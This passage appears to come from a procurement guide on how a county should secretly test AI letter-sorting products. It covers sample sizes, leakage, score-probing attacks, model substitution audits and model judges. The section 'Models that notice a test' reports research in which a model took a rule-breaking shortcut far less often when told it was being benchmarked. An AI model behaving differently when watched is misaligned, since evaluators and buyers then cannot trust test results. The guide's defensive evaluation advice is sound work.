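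The county has no such record for its letters. To create one, it would have to label thousands of letters and run many models on them, and labelling is the work it wants to avoid. An average error of 2 points is also too large to separate close competitors. The later paper *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes the requirements to cover cases where few models have been run on a test, or where they answered different questions, but it still uses other models' answers. These methods make sense for an organisation that runs dozens of models on the same large test. A group of counties with a shared set of letters might eventually be in that position.

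NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a different approach, a model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions. But the method adds assumptions about the data, and NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models. With only three products, the county would have much less information about how hard each letter is. It could reasonably ask a statistician to try the method as a second analysis, but it shouldn't label fewer letters in the hope that the method will make up the difference.

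Past results can still help a small buyer plan. Qiu used the results of only three earlier systems to predict quite accurately the effect of drawing programming tasks from fewer projects. If the county keeps the results for each letter, then when the contract comes up for renewal it will know how often products disagree and how similar letters from the same file are.

The table assumes that the letters are unrelated, each is run once, the products disagree on 15 percent of them, and the test has 80 percent power. Estimates of accuracy assume a score near 85 percent.

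| What the office has to decide | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| How accurate one product is, to within 5 points | About 200 |
| How accurate one product is, to within 3 points | About 550 |
| Which of two products is better, if they are 10 points apart | About 120, shared |
| Which of two products is better, if they are 5 points apart | About 470, shared, or 900 for each product if they sort different letters |
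| Whether any two of three products are 5 points apart | About 630, shared |
| Which of two products is better, if they are 3 points apart | About 1,300, shared |
| Which of two products is better, if they are 2 points apart | About 2,900, shared |
| Whether a product misfiles fewer than 5% of reports of a death | 59 such reports, with no errors |
| Whether a product misfiles fewer than 1% of reports of a death | 299 such reports, with no errors |
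| What accuracy to expect from the winner, to within 5 points | About 200 more, reserved until after the choice |

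## Keeping the test set secret

The county's 500 letters have to stay secret at least until the office has scored every bid. After that, secrecy matters only if the office wants to reuse them. A buyer that uses each letter once therefore needs fairly few precautions.

### How letters get out

Leakage occurs when test items, or information about them, reach a vendor or developer. The best-documented leaks came from people testing models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers from roughly the first year of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms at the time let it train on conversations on the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through its API. Researchers had used the website in 90 of the papers, exposing about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. Some had included the reference answers, and many said they chose the website because it was free.

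The total counts items that OpenAI could have trained on, and outsiders can't tell how many it did. When a paper did not mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had sent the whole dataset, so the total may be too high. But the mistake is easy to repeat. If a clerk pastes ten letters into a personal chat account to see how well AI handles them, the terms that protect business customers don't apply.

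A vendor's own software can also keep copies. The letters usually pass through it on their way to the model, and the vendor may log them to trace faults. If the county emails a folder of scans instead, copies will remain in mailboxes and on laptops. Holding back the reference answers protects the current test but not the next one, because the vendor's staff could label 500 letters themselves within days. A product that searches the web may also send phrases from a letter to a search company. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC reasoning tests, leaves web search off for this reason, according to its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*.

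People who work on the test set can also leak it. A consultant who helps write the scoring guide may advise a bidder the following year, and a clerk who labelled the letters may take a job with one. The office can reduce this risk by storing the answers apart from the letters, giving access to only a few named people and recording who opens the files. ARC Prize Foundation requires board members and staff to disclose any interest in a company whose models it tests, including past or pending jobs, and to stay out of decisions about that company.

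After a public buyer chooses a vendor, losing bidders often have a right to an explanation, and anyone may also be able to request the test under a public-records law. An exemption for examination questions may cover only exams for people, so the county should ask its lawyers before the test. It can answer most inquiries by explaining the test's design and how it counted errors. If the law could still force it to release the letters, it should plan to use them only once.

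The current supplier poses a harder problem when the contract comes up for renewal, because its product will have processed every letter from the past year and the clerks' corrections may have shown it many of the right answers. A test drawn from that mail would give it an unfair advantage over the other bidders. The office can avoid this by setting aside a random share of incoming mail for a few weeks, having clerks sort it by hand, and drawing the test from those letters. The current supplier will still know the county's mail better than its rivals do, but the county would benefit from that knowledge.

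### The FrontierMath dispute

A test can also leak because someone with an interest in the result paid for it. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known.

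In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. It also said it was holding back some problems to check the results. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had believed the test was secret from every developer, and the score became much weaker evidence once they learned it wasn't. For the same reason, a county should be careful about a vendor that offers to pay for labelling the letters or to help write the scoring guide.

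### What developers keep

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current terms for business customers are much stricter than those that applied to the ChatGPT website in 2023. The table gives their API terms as posted in November 2026, from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's page on customer data.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's data | Only with the customer's express permission | Only if the customer opts in |
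| Normal storage of prompts and answers | None by default for most models, but 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse |
| Zero retention | On request, but not normally for the Fable and Mythos models | With OpenAI's prior approval |
| Features that store data even under zero retention | Batch jobs, for 29 days; uploaded files, until the customer deletes them or they expire | Batch jobs, uploaded files and OpenAI's own evaluation service, until the customer deletes them |
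| Longer storage | Up to two years if Anthropic's safety systems flag the content; longer if the law requires it | If the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm |

A buyer could easily lose its protection by accident. Batch processing and evaluation services both store the letters, though batch processing is a convenient way to send 500 at once and an evaluation service seems designed for the job. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement also doesn't cover anything typed into its Console, the web page where customers try out prompts.

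Anthropic stores data from its most capable models because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Its *Covered Models* list included Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some business customers can get a temporary exception for their own internal applications, and Anthropic is introducing a system that lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach to the same problem, in which automated checks look for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, but the company reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

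These terms can change within months. In June 2026, customers who used Claude Fable 5 through AWS, Amazon's cloud service, had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. By November, Anthropic said that data from Amazon's model service would stay in Amazon's environment. The office should save a copy of the terms on the day it runs the test.

The terms also bind the developer only to its own customer, which here is probably the vendor, not the county. If the vendor has an ordinary account, the developer may keep the letters for 30 days even though the county has asked for zero retention. The county needs to know which account, model and features the vendor will use, and what the vendor stores.

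### What scores give away

A vendor can raise its score on letters it has never seen if the office tells it the score after each of many attempts. Suppose the office has 500 letters, half of them appeals, and asks only whether each one is an appeal. The vendor submits random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50 percent by luck, and takes a majority vote among them. After 100 attempts, the vote will get about 60 percent of the 500 letters right. It will still get only about 50 percent right on new letters, because the vendor has learned nothing about appeals.

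In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this attack on 4,000 hidden answers, and the reported score rose well above the score on new items. A vendor could do something similar without meaning to cheat, by repeatedly changing its instructions to the model and keeping the changes that raised the score.

The risk depends on how much information the office gives back. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) measures it in bits, where a yes-or-no answer is one bit. The exact number of correct letters out of 500 can take 501 values, which is about nine bits. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show why this matters. If a vendor has received $b$ bits in total, it can have received at most $2^b$ different messages, so there are at most $2^b$ different products it could submit next. Each of those has a small chance of scoring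 far from its true accuracy, and adding up the chances gives a limit. With a standard bound on chance errors, called Hoeffding's inequality, the score will be within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy with probability at least $1-\beta$, where $n$ is the number of letters. The table uses 500 random letters and a probability of 95 percent.

| What the vendor learns after each attempt | Bits per attempt | Largest likely error in the score after ten attempts |
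|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 points |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 10 points |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 18 points |
| Exact score | 9.0 | 26 points |
| Which letters it got right | 500 | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and even the 6 points in the top row is about twice the usual margin of error. An honest vendor would come nowhere near the figures in the lower rows, but the last row describes a real danger. With six categories, a vendor that submits its own answers could learn the right answer for all 500 letters in five attempts, by labeling every letter "change of address", then every letter "change in income", and so on.

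### The Ladder and reusable holdouts

Testers who run a competition or a permanent ranking can't avoid repeated attempts. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for them. It compares each new score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is higher by a set margin, the participant sees it, rounded; otherwise the participant sees the old best again. So small gains that could be due to luck reveal almost nothing. The tester can choose the margin in advance or use a variant that sets it at one standard error of the difference between the two attempts. That margin would be about 1.7 points for 500 letters if the attempts disagreed on 15 percent of them.

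The Ladder's advantage grows with the number of attempts, $k$. Apart from constant factors, the attack can push the error under ordinary score reporting to at least the expression on the left, while the Ladder keeps the error in the best score below the one on the right:

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 500 items, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the left-hand expression by 10 but the right-hand one by only about 1.13. The guarantee assumes a well-chosen fixed margin and one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A county could face the same problem if three resellers bid with the same underlying product and compare results.

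Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout for developers who have both open data and a hidden set. The developer asks whether its result on the open data holds up on the hidden set. If the two results are close, it learns only that; otherwise, it gets the hidden-set result with random noise added. The hidden set can stay reliable through a huge number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. The method suits large collections of data, and 24 practice letters are far too few to serve as the open set.

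Repeated scoring often does little harm in practice. Blum and Hardt recomputed the results of a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. They found little overfitting despite 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores. They suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder.

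That explanation is weaker when a tester reports several scores, as the county would if it gave separate results for appeals and reports of a death. Each score has its own record to beat, so more attempts set a record and reveal something about the test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran a version of the majority-vote attack on four collections of language-model tests. When the attacker saw each task's score only if it beat the previous best for that task, it finished first on the hidden test but not on new items in 95 percent of trials. When it saw only new records in the overall score, it did so in 49 percent.

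Those attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 attempts, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A county that allows two or three attempts does not face that danger. It can give each vendor one scored run, allow another only if the product crashed, and release no scores until the choice is final. It should then give each vendor an overall score rounded to the nearest point, and never a list of the letters its product got wrong. Vendors can sort out technical problems on the practice letters.

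If the office has to allow several rounds, it can copy Kaggle's usual arrangement, which *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes. Kaggle calculates live scores on one part of the test set and scores another part only at the end, to produce the final ranking.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC tests show how a tester can manage secrecy over several years. Each version has public tasks and two hidden sets. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation lists 120 tasks in each hidden set. The foundation calls one set "semi-private" because it sends those tasks to developers' APIs. It requires zero-retention agreements from the developers but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It has never exposed the other, private set to outside companies.

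The foundation also learned to limit what participants could infer about the private set from their scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* reports that by 2024 participants had received about 10,000 scores on the first version's private set of 100 tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, although the scores were spread across many teams and each team may have learned little. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* describes the arrangement for the 2025 competition, in which the foundation calculated live scores on the semi-private set and planned to report scores on the private set only once, after entries had closed.

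Strict secrecy can prevent a buyer from testing some products. In June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have left copies of the hidden tasks with the company. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A county that is equally strict might have to exclude the best product on its shortlist. If it plans to retire the letters after the test, it can more easily accept 30 days' storage, provided that the arrangement meets its privacy obligations.

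The county's three groups of letters can work in a similar way. Every bidder can see the 24 practice letters, the 500 go to vendors' services once, and the 200 reserved letters stay in the building until the office tests the winner on them. Public rankings can use the same division. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, publishes scores for more than 50 models but releases only example items that are not in the live test.

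### Comparing the protections

| Protection | How well it hides the letters | Cost to the buyer | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Deter misuse but cannot prevent it | Legal time | The vendor and developer, and the chance that a breach would come to light |
| Zero-retention account | Leaves no routine stored copy with the developer | Approval, and the loss of some models and features | The developer's systems and the vendor's own logs |
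| Buyer's own machines | Well, if the machines have no outside connection | Hardware and technical staff | Its own staff |
| Neutral operator | Well, if the vendor hands over its system | The operator's fee | The operator |
| Secure hardware | Well, and also hides the model from the buyer | Specialist set-up, with little extra computing | The chip maker and the software inside |
| Cryptographic computation | Very well, and also hides the model's weights | Hundreds of times more computing, or worse | The mathematics, and usually that both sides run the agreed program |

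Running the product on the county's own computers is the simplest strong protection, but many vendors won't allow it because they would have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which a customer could copy. A neutral operator solves this problem only if both sides trust it.

Secure hardware is meant for cases where neither side wants to trust anyone with its secrets. It creates a sealed area inside a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The vendor encrypts its model and the county encrypts its letters, both with a key that belongs to the sealed area. The hardware decrypts them inside, runs the test and releases only the results. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that can do this and another that uses cryptography alone. In the cryptographic version, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and compute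 the result together, without either side seeing the other's data.

They tested both methods on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. An ordinary run took 0.0530 seconds per item, and secure hardware raised that to 0.0535, about 1 percent more. On three other models the increase was 2 to 18 percent. The cryptographic version took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as an ordinary run, and the two machines exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 items. At that rate, 500 letters would take less than two hours but need more than 19,000 gigabytes of traffic. The cryptographic version also requires both sides to know the model's design, though not its weights.

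These models are far smaller than those in today's leading products, and the timings cover only the model. A letter-sorting product also has scanning software and perhaps a search system, and the vendor would have to fit all of these inside the sealed area. Secure hardware also doesn't prevent test information from leaking through scores. It makes most sense for an organisation that tests many vendors on the same expensive items. A county buying one product can get most of the protection it needs from a written promise not to keep or train on the letters, a zero-retention account where one is available, and new letters for the next tender.

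### Finding out whether a set has leaked

Some test makers put a marker string, a long random code, in every file. A developer that wants to keep tests out of its training data can search for the code and remove those files. If a model can later complete the code from its first few characters, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy. A model that can't complete the code may still have been trained on the items, because anyone can delete the code before reposting a file. Marker strings are not much use for testing a product that returns only a category, because it can't output the code.

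The county can use the same idea to trace copies. It already has to replace claimants' names and account numbers with invented ones, so it could give each vendor's copy a different set of account numbers. If a letter turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the county can tell from the account number which copy it came from. The different numbers must not make the letter easier or harder to sort.

Altering old test items is another way to check for leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden test's rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. At renewal, the office could take 50 old letters and change a sentence or two in each so that it belongs in a different category. A product that often gives the old category may have memorized the letters. It may also have missed the changes, so the office should try the same letters on a product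 that has never been given the originals.

The most practical way to detect a leak is to compare a product's scores on old and fresh test items. If it does much better on the old ones, they may have leaked. ARC Prize Foundation uses a slightly different comparison, tracking the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can tune their models to the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have become just as familiar.

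But fresh letters may be harder, perhaps because the county has changed a form. The office can check this with a free model that it downloads before the first test and keeps unchanged. That model can't have learned from the leak, so any drop in its score on the fresh letters shows how much harder they are for it.

Even with this correction, the alarm reliably detects only large leaks. Suppose the office has 500 old letters and 500 fresh ones, and the product and the free model disagree on 15 percent of each. The standard error of the change in the gap between the two models' scores is about 2.4 points. A leak would have to raise the product's score by about 7 points for the office to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the alarm doesn't go off, that is therefore poor evidence that the old letters are safe to use again.

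### Retiring letters

Retiring letters according to who has seen them is safer than waiting for signs of a leak. Once the office has sent a letter to a vendor's service, it should not use that letter to compare products in a later tender, even if the vendor promised to delete it. A letter processed only on the county's own disconnected machines can stay in use, as long as no vendor has learned how its product did on that letter. If someone has posted a letter online or pasted it into a chat account, the office should remove it immediately and, if there is time, replace it before the test. The office also has to relabel or retire letters whenever the categories change.

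ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its test about once a year, so that the leading models face new tasks as the older tasks become more exposed. A county that signs a four-year contract needs new letters only every four years. It can give every bidder the same set of old letters as practice for the next tender, or hold some back for the comparison with new letters.

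## Running and scoring the test

A vendor that controls how its product runs during the test can get a misleading score even on secret letters. Before test day, the county has to decide who will operate the products, what limits will apply and how staff will mark the results.

### Who operates the product

| Who runs the product | What the vendor could do | What the office can see |
|---|---|---|
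| The office, on its own machines | Supply a version built for the test | Every output, the time it took and the computing it used |
| The office, through an account | Switch to a stronger model during the test, or pass hard letters to a person | Every output and the time it took |
| The vendor, with office staff watching | Use special settings, or run a letter again if nobody stops it | Whatever appears on the screen |
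| The vendor alone, returning outputs | Run each letter many times, keep the best answer or correct it by hand | The final outputs |

The last arrangement, which Ontario used when it accepted offline submissions, gives the weakest evidence. Suppose a product sorts 80 percent of letters correctly every time, 10 percent incorrectly every time, and the other 10 percent correctly half the time. It will score about 85 percent. If the vendor runs every letter five times and its staff pick the best answer, the score rises to nearly 90 percent. If they also correct the mistakes, it rises to 100 percent. The vendor won't do this extra work once the county is using the product.

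A small office should usually run the test through an ordinary customer account. The office should record how long each answer takes, because if a product sorts typed letters in four seconds but takes ten minutes for handwritten ones, a person may be sorting the handwritten ones.

If the vendor has to operate the product, the office can collect the outputs before anyone has time to change them. Frost, Collier and colleagues describe in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* how McLeod Health, a non-profit hospital group in the Carolinas, did this in 2024 with products that write notes from medical consultations. Three doctors held 15 scripted visits with staff who played patients. The scripts included interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patients. Three vendors sat in the front row, recorded the visits with their own products and handed over the notes at once.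 A fourth vendor worked from recordings, so the test was not quite equal, but McLeod later ruled that vendor out over price and contract terms.

### Equal conditions

Every product should get the same letters, file format and list of categories. The web search rule, time limit, spending limit and number of runs per letter should also be the same, because uneven limits can badly distort a comparison, as they probably did on SWE-bench Pro. The office should decide in advance how to count a letter that a product fails to answer. Counting it as an error makes sense if a clerk would have to sort that letter in real use.

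Whether vendors should configure their own products is harder to settle. The case for letting them is that the county is buying a whole product, which the vendor knows best how to set up. Using the same instructions for every product would favour whichever one they happened to suit. The software around a model also affects performance, as the results for GPT-5.2 Codex showed.

The argument against letting vendors configure their own systems for the test is that the score then partly measures how much effort the vendor put into the sale. A large firm can assign three engineers to a tender but provide none to the customer after the sale. It can also choose settings that are too expensive for daily use.

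The office can let vendors configure their products, within limits. Each vendor sets up its product using only the 24 practice letters, hands over a written record of the settings by a deadline, and quotes a price for running the product that way. A product that runs its model five times on each letter and takes the majority answer is a fair entry, because the county will get the same five runs in regular use. The office could also test each product with its standard settings and report that score separately. If a product scores 92 percent after the vendor's work and 81 percent without it, the county will probably need the vendor's help every time it changes a category.

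For each output, the office should record the date, the software version, the instructions, the settings and the exact version of the model. Some model names always point to the developer's newest release, so a name alone may not identify what the county tested.

### Whether the county gets the model it tested

Model substitution means that a vendor supplies customers with a different model from the one that was tested. It might do this to save money or to cope with heavy demand.

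The clearest evidence that sellers sometimes supply a different model from the one they advertise comes from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models in places where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models sold by three of these services, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. These rates are a poor guide to what the county should expect from an established vendor with a public contract, because such a vendor has much more to lose. They do show that a product can fall far short of its label without its customers noticing.

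Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family but not their size, and that a hidden instruction could often make them give a false name.

A statistical test compares what the models write. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected two piles of answers to the same 25 prompts, one from a trusted copy of a model and one from the service under suspicion. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token or character. The test then calculates

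$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

where $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{SS}$ is the average between two from the service, and $\bar{k}_{RS}$ is the average between one of each. If answers match at 12 positions within each pile but at only 9 across the piles, $D$ is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both piles came from the same model, $D$ should be close to zero.

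To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recalculate $D$ each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the tester reports a difference.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for altered models, such as those compressed by storing their weights less precisely to cut costs. It detected every swap for a completely different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, it flagged 11, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause, so those services may have been running compressed copies or different settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.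 It was one of the nine companies in the study, and all its services passed.

Cai and colleagues found that the same kind of test was much worse at detecting compressed models. On smaller models, it caught compression less than 20 percent of the time. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. Compression may not matter much to a buyer if accuracy holds up. One large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on MMLU before compression and 77.8 percent after. But compression lowered a small Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 20.4 to 15.2 percent.

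A newer method, described by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asks models to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices can be used to identify it. An audit asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set from the official service. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In 15 of every 16 cases in that average, the service had swapped in another model, so the audit could still raise false alarms for up to 8 percent of honest services.

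The fingerprint also changes with the settings, and for some models even a small change, such as adding a neutral instruction, often sets off the alarm. A letter-sorting product gives its model pages of instructions and may return only a category, so the county probably couldn't use this audit without the vendor's help. All these methods can also miss a provider that recognises test questions and treats them differently.

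The county can use its own letters instead. Suppose it ran every letter twice during the test, and the product changed its answer on 10 of the 500. When the vendor delivers the product, the office runs the letters again and finds that 30 answers differ from the first run. That is too many to explain by chance, so the office should ask the vendor what changed. It should also check the new score, because the changed answers may be better.

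Secure hardware can give stronger proof because it can produce a signed record of the software and model it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced total output by less than 3 percent when a small model served 64 requests at once. But the vendor has to offer this service, and the county needs the same kind of record from test day for comparison.

### Human raters

A computer can mark letter categories by comparing them with the reference answers. If the product also drafts replies to claimants, people have to judge the drafts, and they may favor a vendor they have heard of. The office can prevent this by removing names and logos, converting every draft to plain text and shuffling the order.

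McLeod gave its 25 raters plain-text notes labelled only with the invented patient's name and number. Working separately, the raters ranked the vendors, giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Vendor 1 got 57 points, vendor 2 got 44 and vendor 3 got 25. The doctors among the raters ranked the vendors in the same order.

The raters ranked whole vendors instead of marking each note, so the published results don't show whether they agreed about which notes were bad. Collecting 25 opinions also doesn't increase the sample beyond 15 visits.

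The county would learn more by having staff mark each draft against the scoring guide. The same person should mark all three products' drafts for a given letter, so that a rater's strictness affects every vendor equally. Before marking the rest, two raters should both mark the same set of about 60 drafts, and the office can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, as it did for the reference answers. For grades such as "poor", "good" and "excellent", a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "poor" and "excellent" as worse than one between "good" and "excellent". If agreement is low, the scoring guide needs revision.

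McLeod chose vendor 2, although another product had written better notes. The top two vendors had demonstrated their products working with the hospital's record system, and about 90 percent of the nearly 20 doctors who saw both demonstrations preferred vendor 2. Technical staff agreed, partly because the product could do more than write notes. McLeod then cancelled a planned side-by-side trial. A hospital can reasonably accept slightly worse notes for a product that fits its work better. But this second stage had few of the first stage's protections, because the doctors knew which vendor they were watching and the vendors ran the demonstrations themselves.

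### Model judges

Marking 500 drafts from each of three vendors means reading 1,500 drafts, so an office may want a model judge (a language model that marks another system's answers) to do most of the marking. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, their choice between two answers can depend on which comes first, and they often favour text from their own model or a close relative. The office can counter the last two biases by asking for each comparison twice with the order reversed, and by choosing a judge from a developer that supplies none of the bidders. It also has to protect the letters from the judge's developer, or run the judge on its own computers.

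None of this shows that the judge is right, so staff should also mark a random sample without seeing the judge's marks. In this invented example, the judge marks all 500 drafts from each of two products, and staff mark both products' drafts for the same 100 letters.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, all 500 drafts | 84% | 80% |
| Judge passes, sample of 100 | 85% | 78% |
| Staff pass, same 100 | 79% | 81% |
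| Corrected score | 78% | 83% |

The corrected score is

$$\text{judge on all} + (\text{staff on sample} - \text{judge on sample})$$

Product A's corrected score is 84 + (79 − 85) = 78. The judge scored A 6 points too high and B 3 points too low, which was enough to change which product led. With so few human marks, B's corrected lead could still be due to chance, but the office has no good reason to trust A's original lead. A single agreement rate across both products would have hidden the problem, so the office has to check the judge separately on each product.

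The judge may also save less work than it seems to. If it disagreed with staff on 12 of product A's 100 drafts, the standard error of the corrected score would be about 3.6 points, compared with 4.1 for the staff's 100 marks alone. The judge's 500 marks would then add about as much information as 35 more human marks. If the judge disagreed on only 3 percent, the combined marks would be worth nearly 300 human marks.

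### Models that notice a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the output of some models now mentions that they may be under test, which could matter if they behave differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark.

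*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models and found that telling them about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was meant to measure did. Both experiments concern rule-breaking and safety, and a product that sorts letters has less opportunity to change its behavior for a test. Still, the county can easily avoid giving hints. It should use ordinary file names instead of "test_letter_017" and send the letters by the same route as daily mail. Using real letters also helps, because they look like the product's normal work.

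### Acceptance and updates

The county should test the product again when the vendor delivers it, before clerks start to rely on it. Running the original 500 letters will show whether the product still behaves as it did on test day. The vendor has had those letters and may have tuned its product to them, so the office should also run the 200 reserved letters.

Every later update can change the result. Suppose the county chose product A because it sorted 90 percent of the letters correctly, compared with 85 percent for product B. The vendor then moves product A to a newer model, and the office runs the 500 letters again. Leaving aside the weights for different types of letter, the results are:

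| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 405 | 45 |
| Wrong before the update | 15 | 35 |

Product A now scores 84 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −9 to −3 points, so the decline is almost certainly real, and the 5-point lead that decided the purchase is gone. Updates can also improve a product, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model did at all four health systems that tested it.

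An update can even raise the overall score while making the worst mistakes more common. Suppose product A used to file 57 of the 60 reports of a death correctly and now files 48 correctly, while its accuracy on everything else rises by one percentage point. Reports of a death are only 2 percent of the mail, so weighted accuracy still goes up by about 0.7 points. But the share of death reports it misfiles has risen from 5 to 20 percent. A county that receives 1,000 death reports a year would have 200 misfiled instead of 50.

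The old letters are better evidence of a decline than of an improvement, because a fall in the score is hard to explain unless the product has got worse, while a rise may only mean that the vendor has trained on the letters. If an update appears to help, the office should confirm the improvement on fresh letters. Since vendors don't always announce updates, the office can run 50 old letters every week and look for a jump in the number of changed answers.

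### Monitoring live work

According to Ho and colleagues, White House memos from 2024 and 2025 recommend that federal agencies monitor deployed AI systems for degradation or changes. The 2025 purchasing memo also calls for surveillance plans with measurable outcomes.

For the county, the outcome could be the error rate on a random sample of live mail. Each week clerks sort 50 letters by hand without seeing the product's answers, because people who see an answer first tend to accept it. If accuracy falls from 85 percent to 80, a sample of 200 letters a month gives the office about an even chance of detecting the fall in the first month and about a 90 percent chance after three months. Complaints and rerouted letters may give an earlier warning, but they miss mistakes that nobody notices.

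The sample will contain only about four death reports a month, so the office should check death reports separately, using its list of claims closed because the claimant died.

The office also needs to measure what it is worried about. During McLeod's 90-day pilot, 23 clinicians spent 28 percent less time on notes. The pilot measured accuracy with a survey, in which 18 clinicians gave a median score of 7.5 out of 10. Such a survey can reveal widespread annoyance, but clinicians can't report errors they missed.

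If the product's accuracy falls with no sign of an update, the letters may have become harder. The office can check this with the free model it has kept unchanged since the first test. If the letters are harder, a different vendor's product might do no better.

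## Writing a secret test into the tender and the contract

A public buyer has to tell vendors about a test before they bid, because purchasing law generally requires it to announce how it will choose a winner and to treat every bidder alike. A vendor that loses because of 500 letters it could not see in advance may argue that the office did neither. Buyers usually address this by publishing everything about the test except the items. The county would announce the task, the formula for the score, the weight of that score in the decision and any minimum threshold (a score that a bid must reach on one criterion or fail, whatever its total).

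### What bidders have a right to know

In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *TNS Dimarso* (C-6/15) that a public buyer need not tell bidders in advance how it will evaluate and rank their bids. The Flemish regional government had invited bids for a housing survey and announced two criteria, quality and price, each worth 50 points out of 100. A losing research firm objected that the government had not announced it would grade quality as high, satisfactory or low. The court added that the evaluation method must not change the announced criteria or their weights, and that the buyer should normally settle it before opening the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism.

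That case was about a grading scale, so it supports hidden test items only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because the letters measure a criterion the county has announced. The county can meet the timing condition by finishing the test set before it opens any bid.

The condition on weights is easy to break by accident or design, because a test's real weight also depends on the formula that converts scores into points. Suppose accuracy carries 40 of 100 points, and three products score 84, 86 and 90 percent. If the office multiplies each score by 0.4, the best product gains 2.4 points over the worst. If it gives the best product 40 points and the worst none, the same gap is worth 40 points. The office should publish the formula so that it can't change the test's real weight after seeing the bids.

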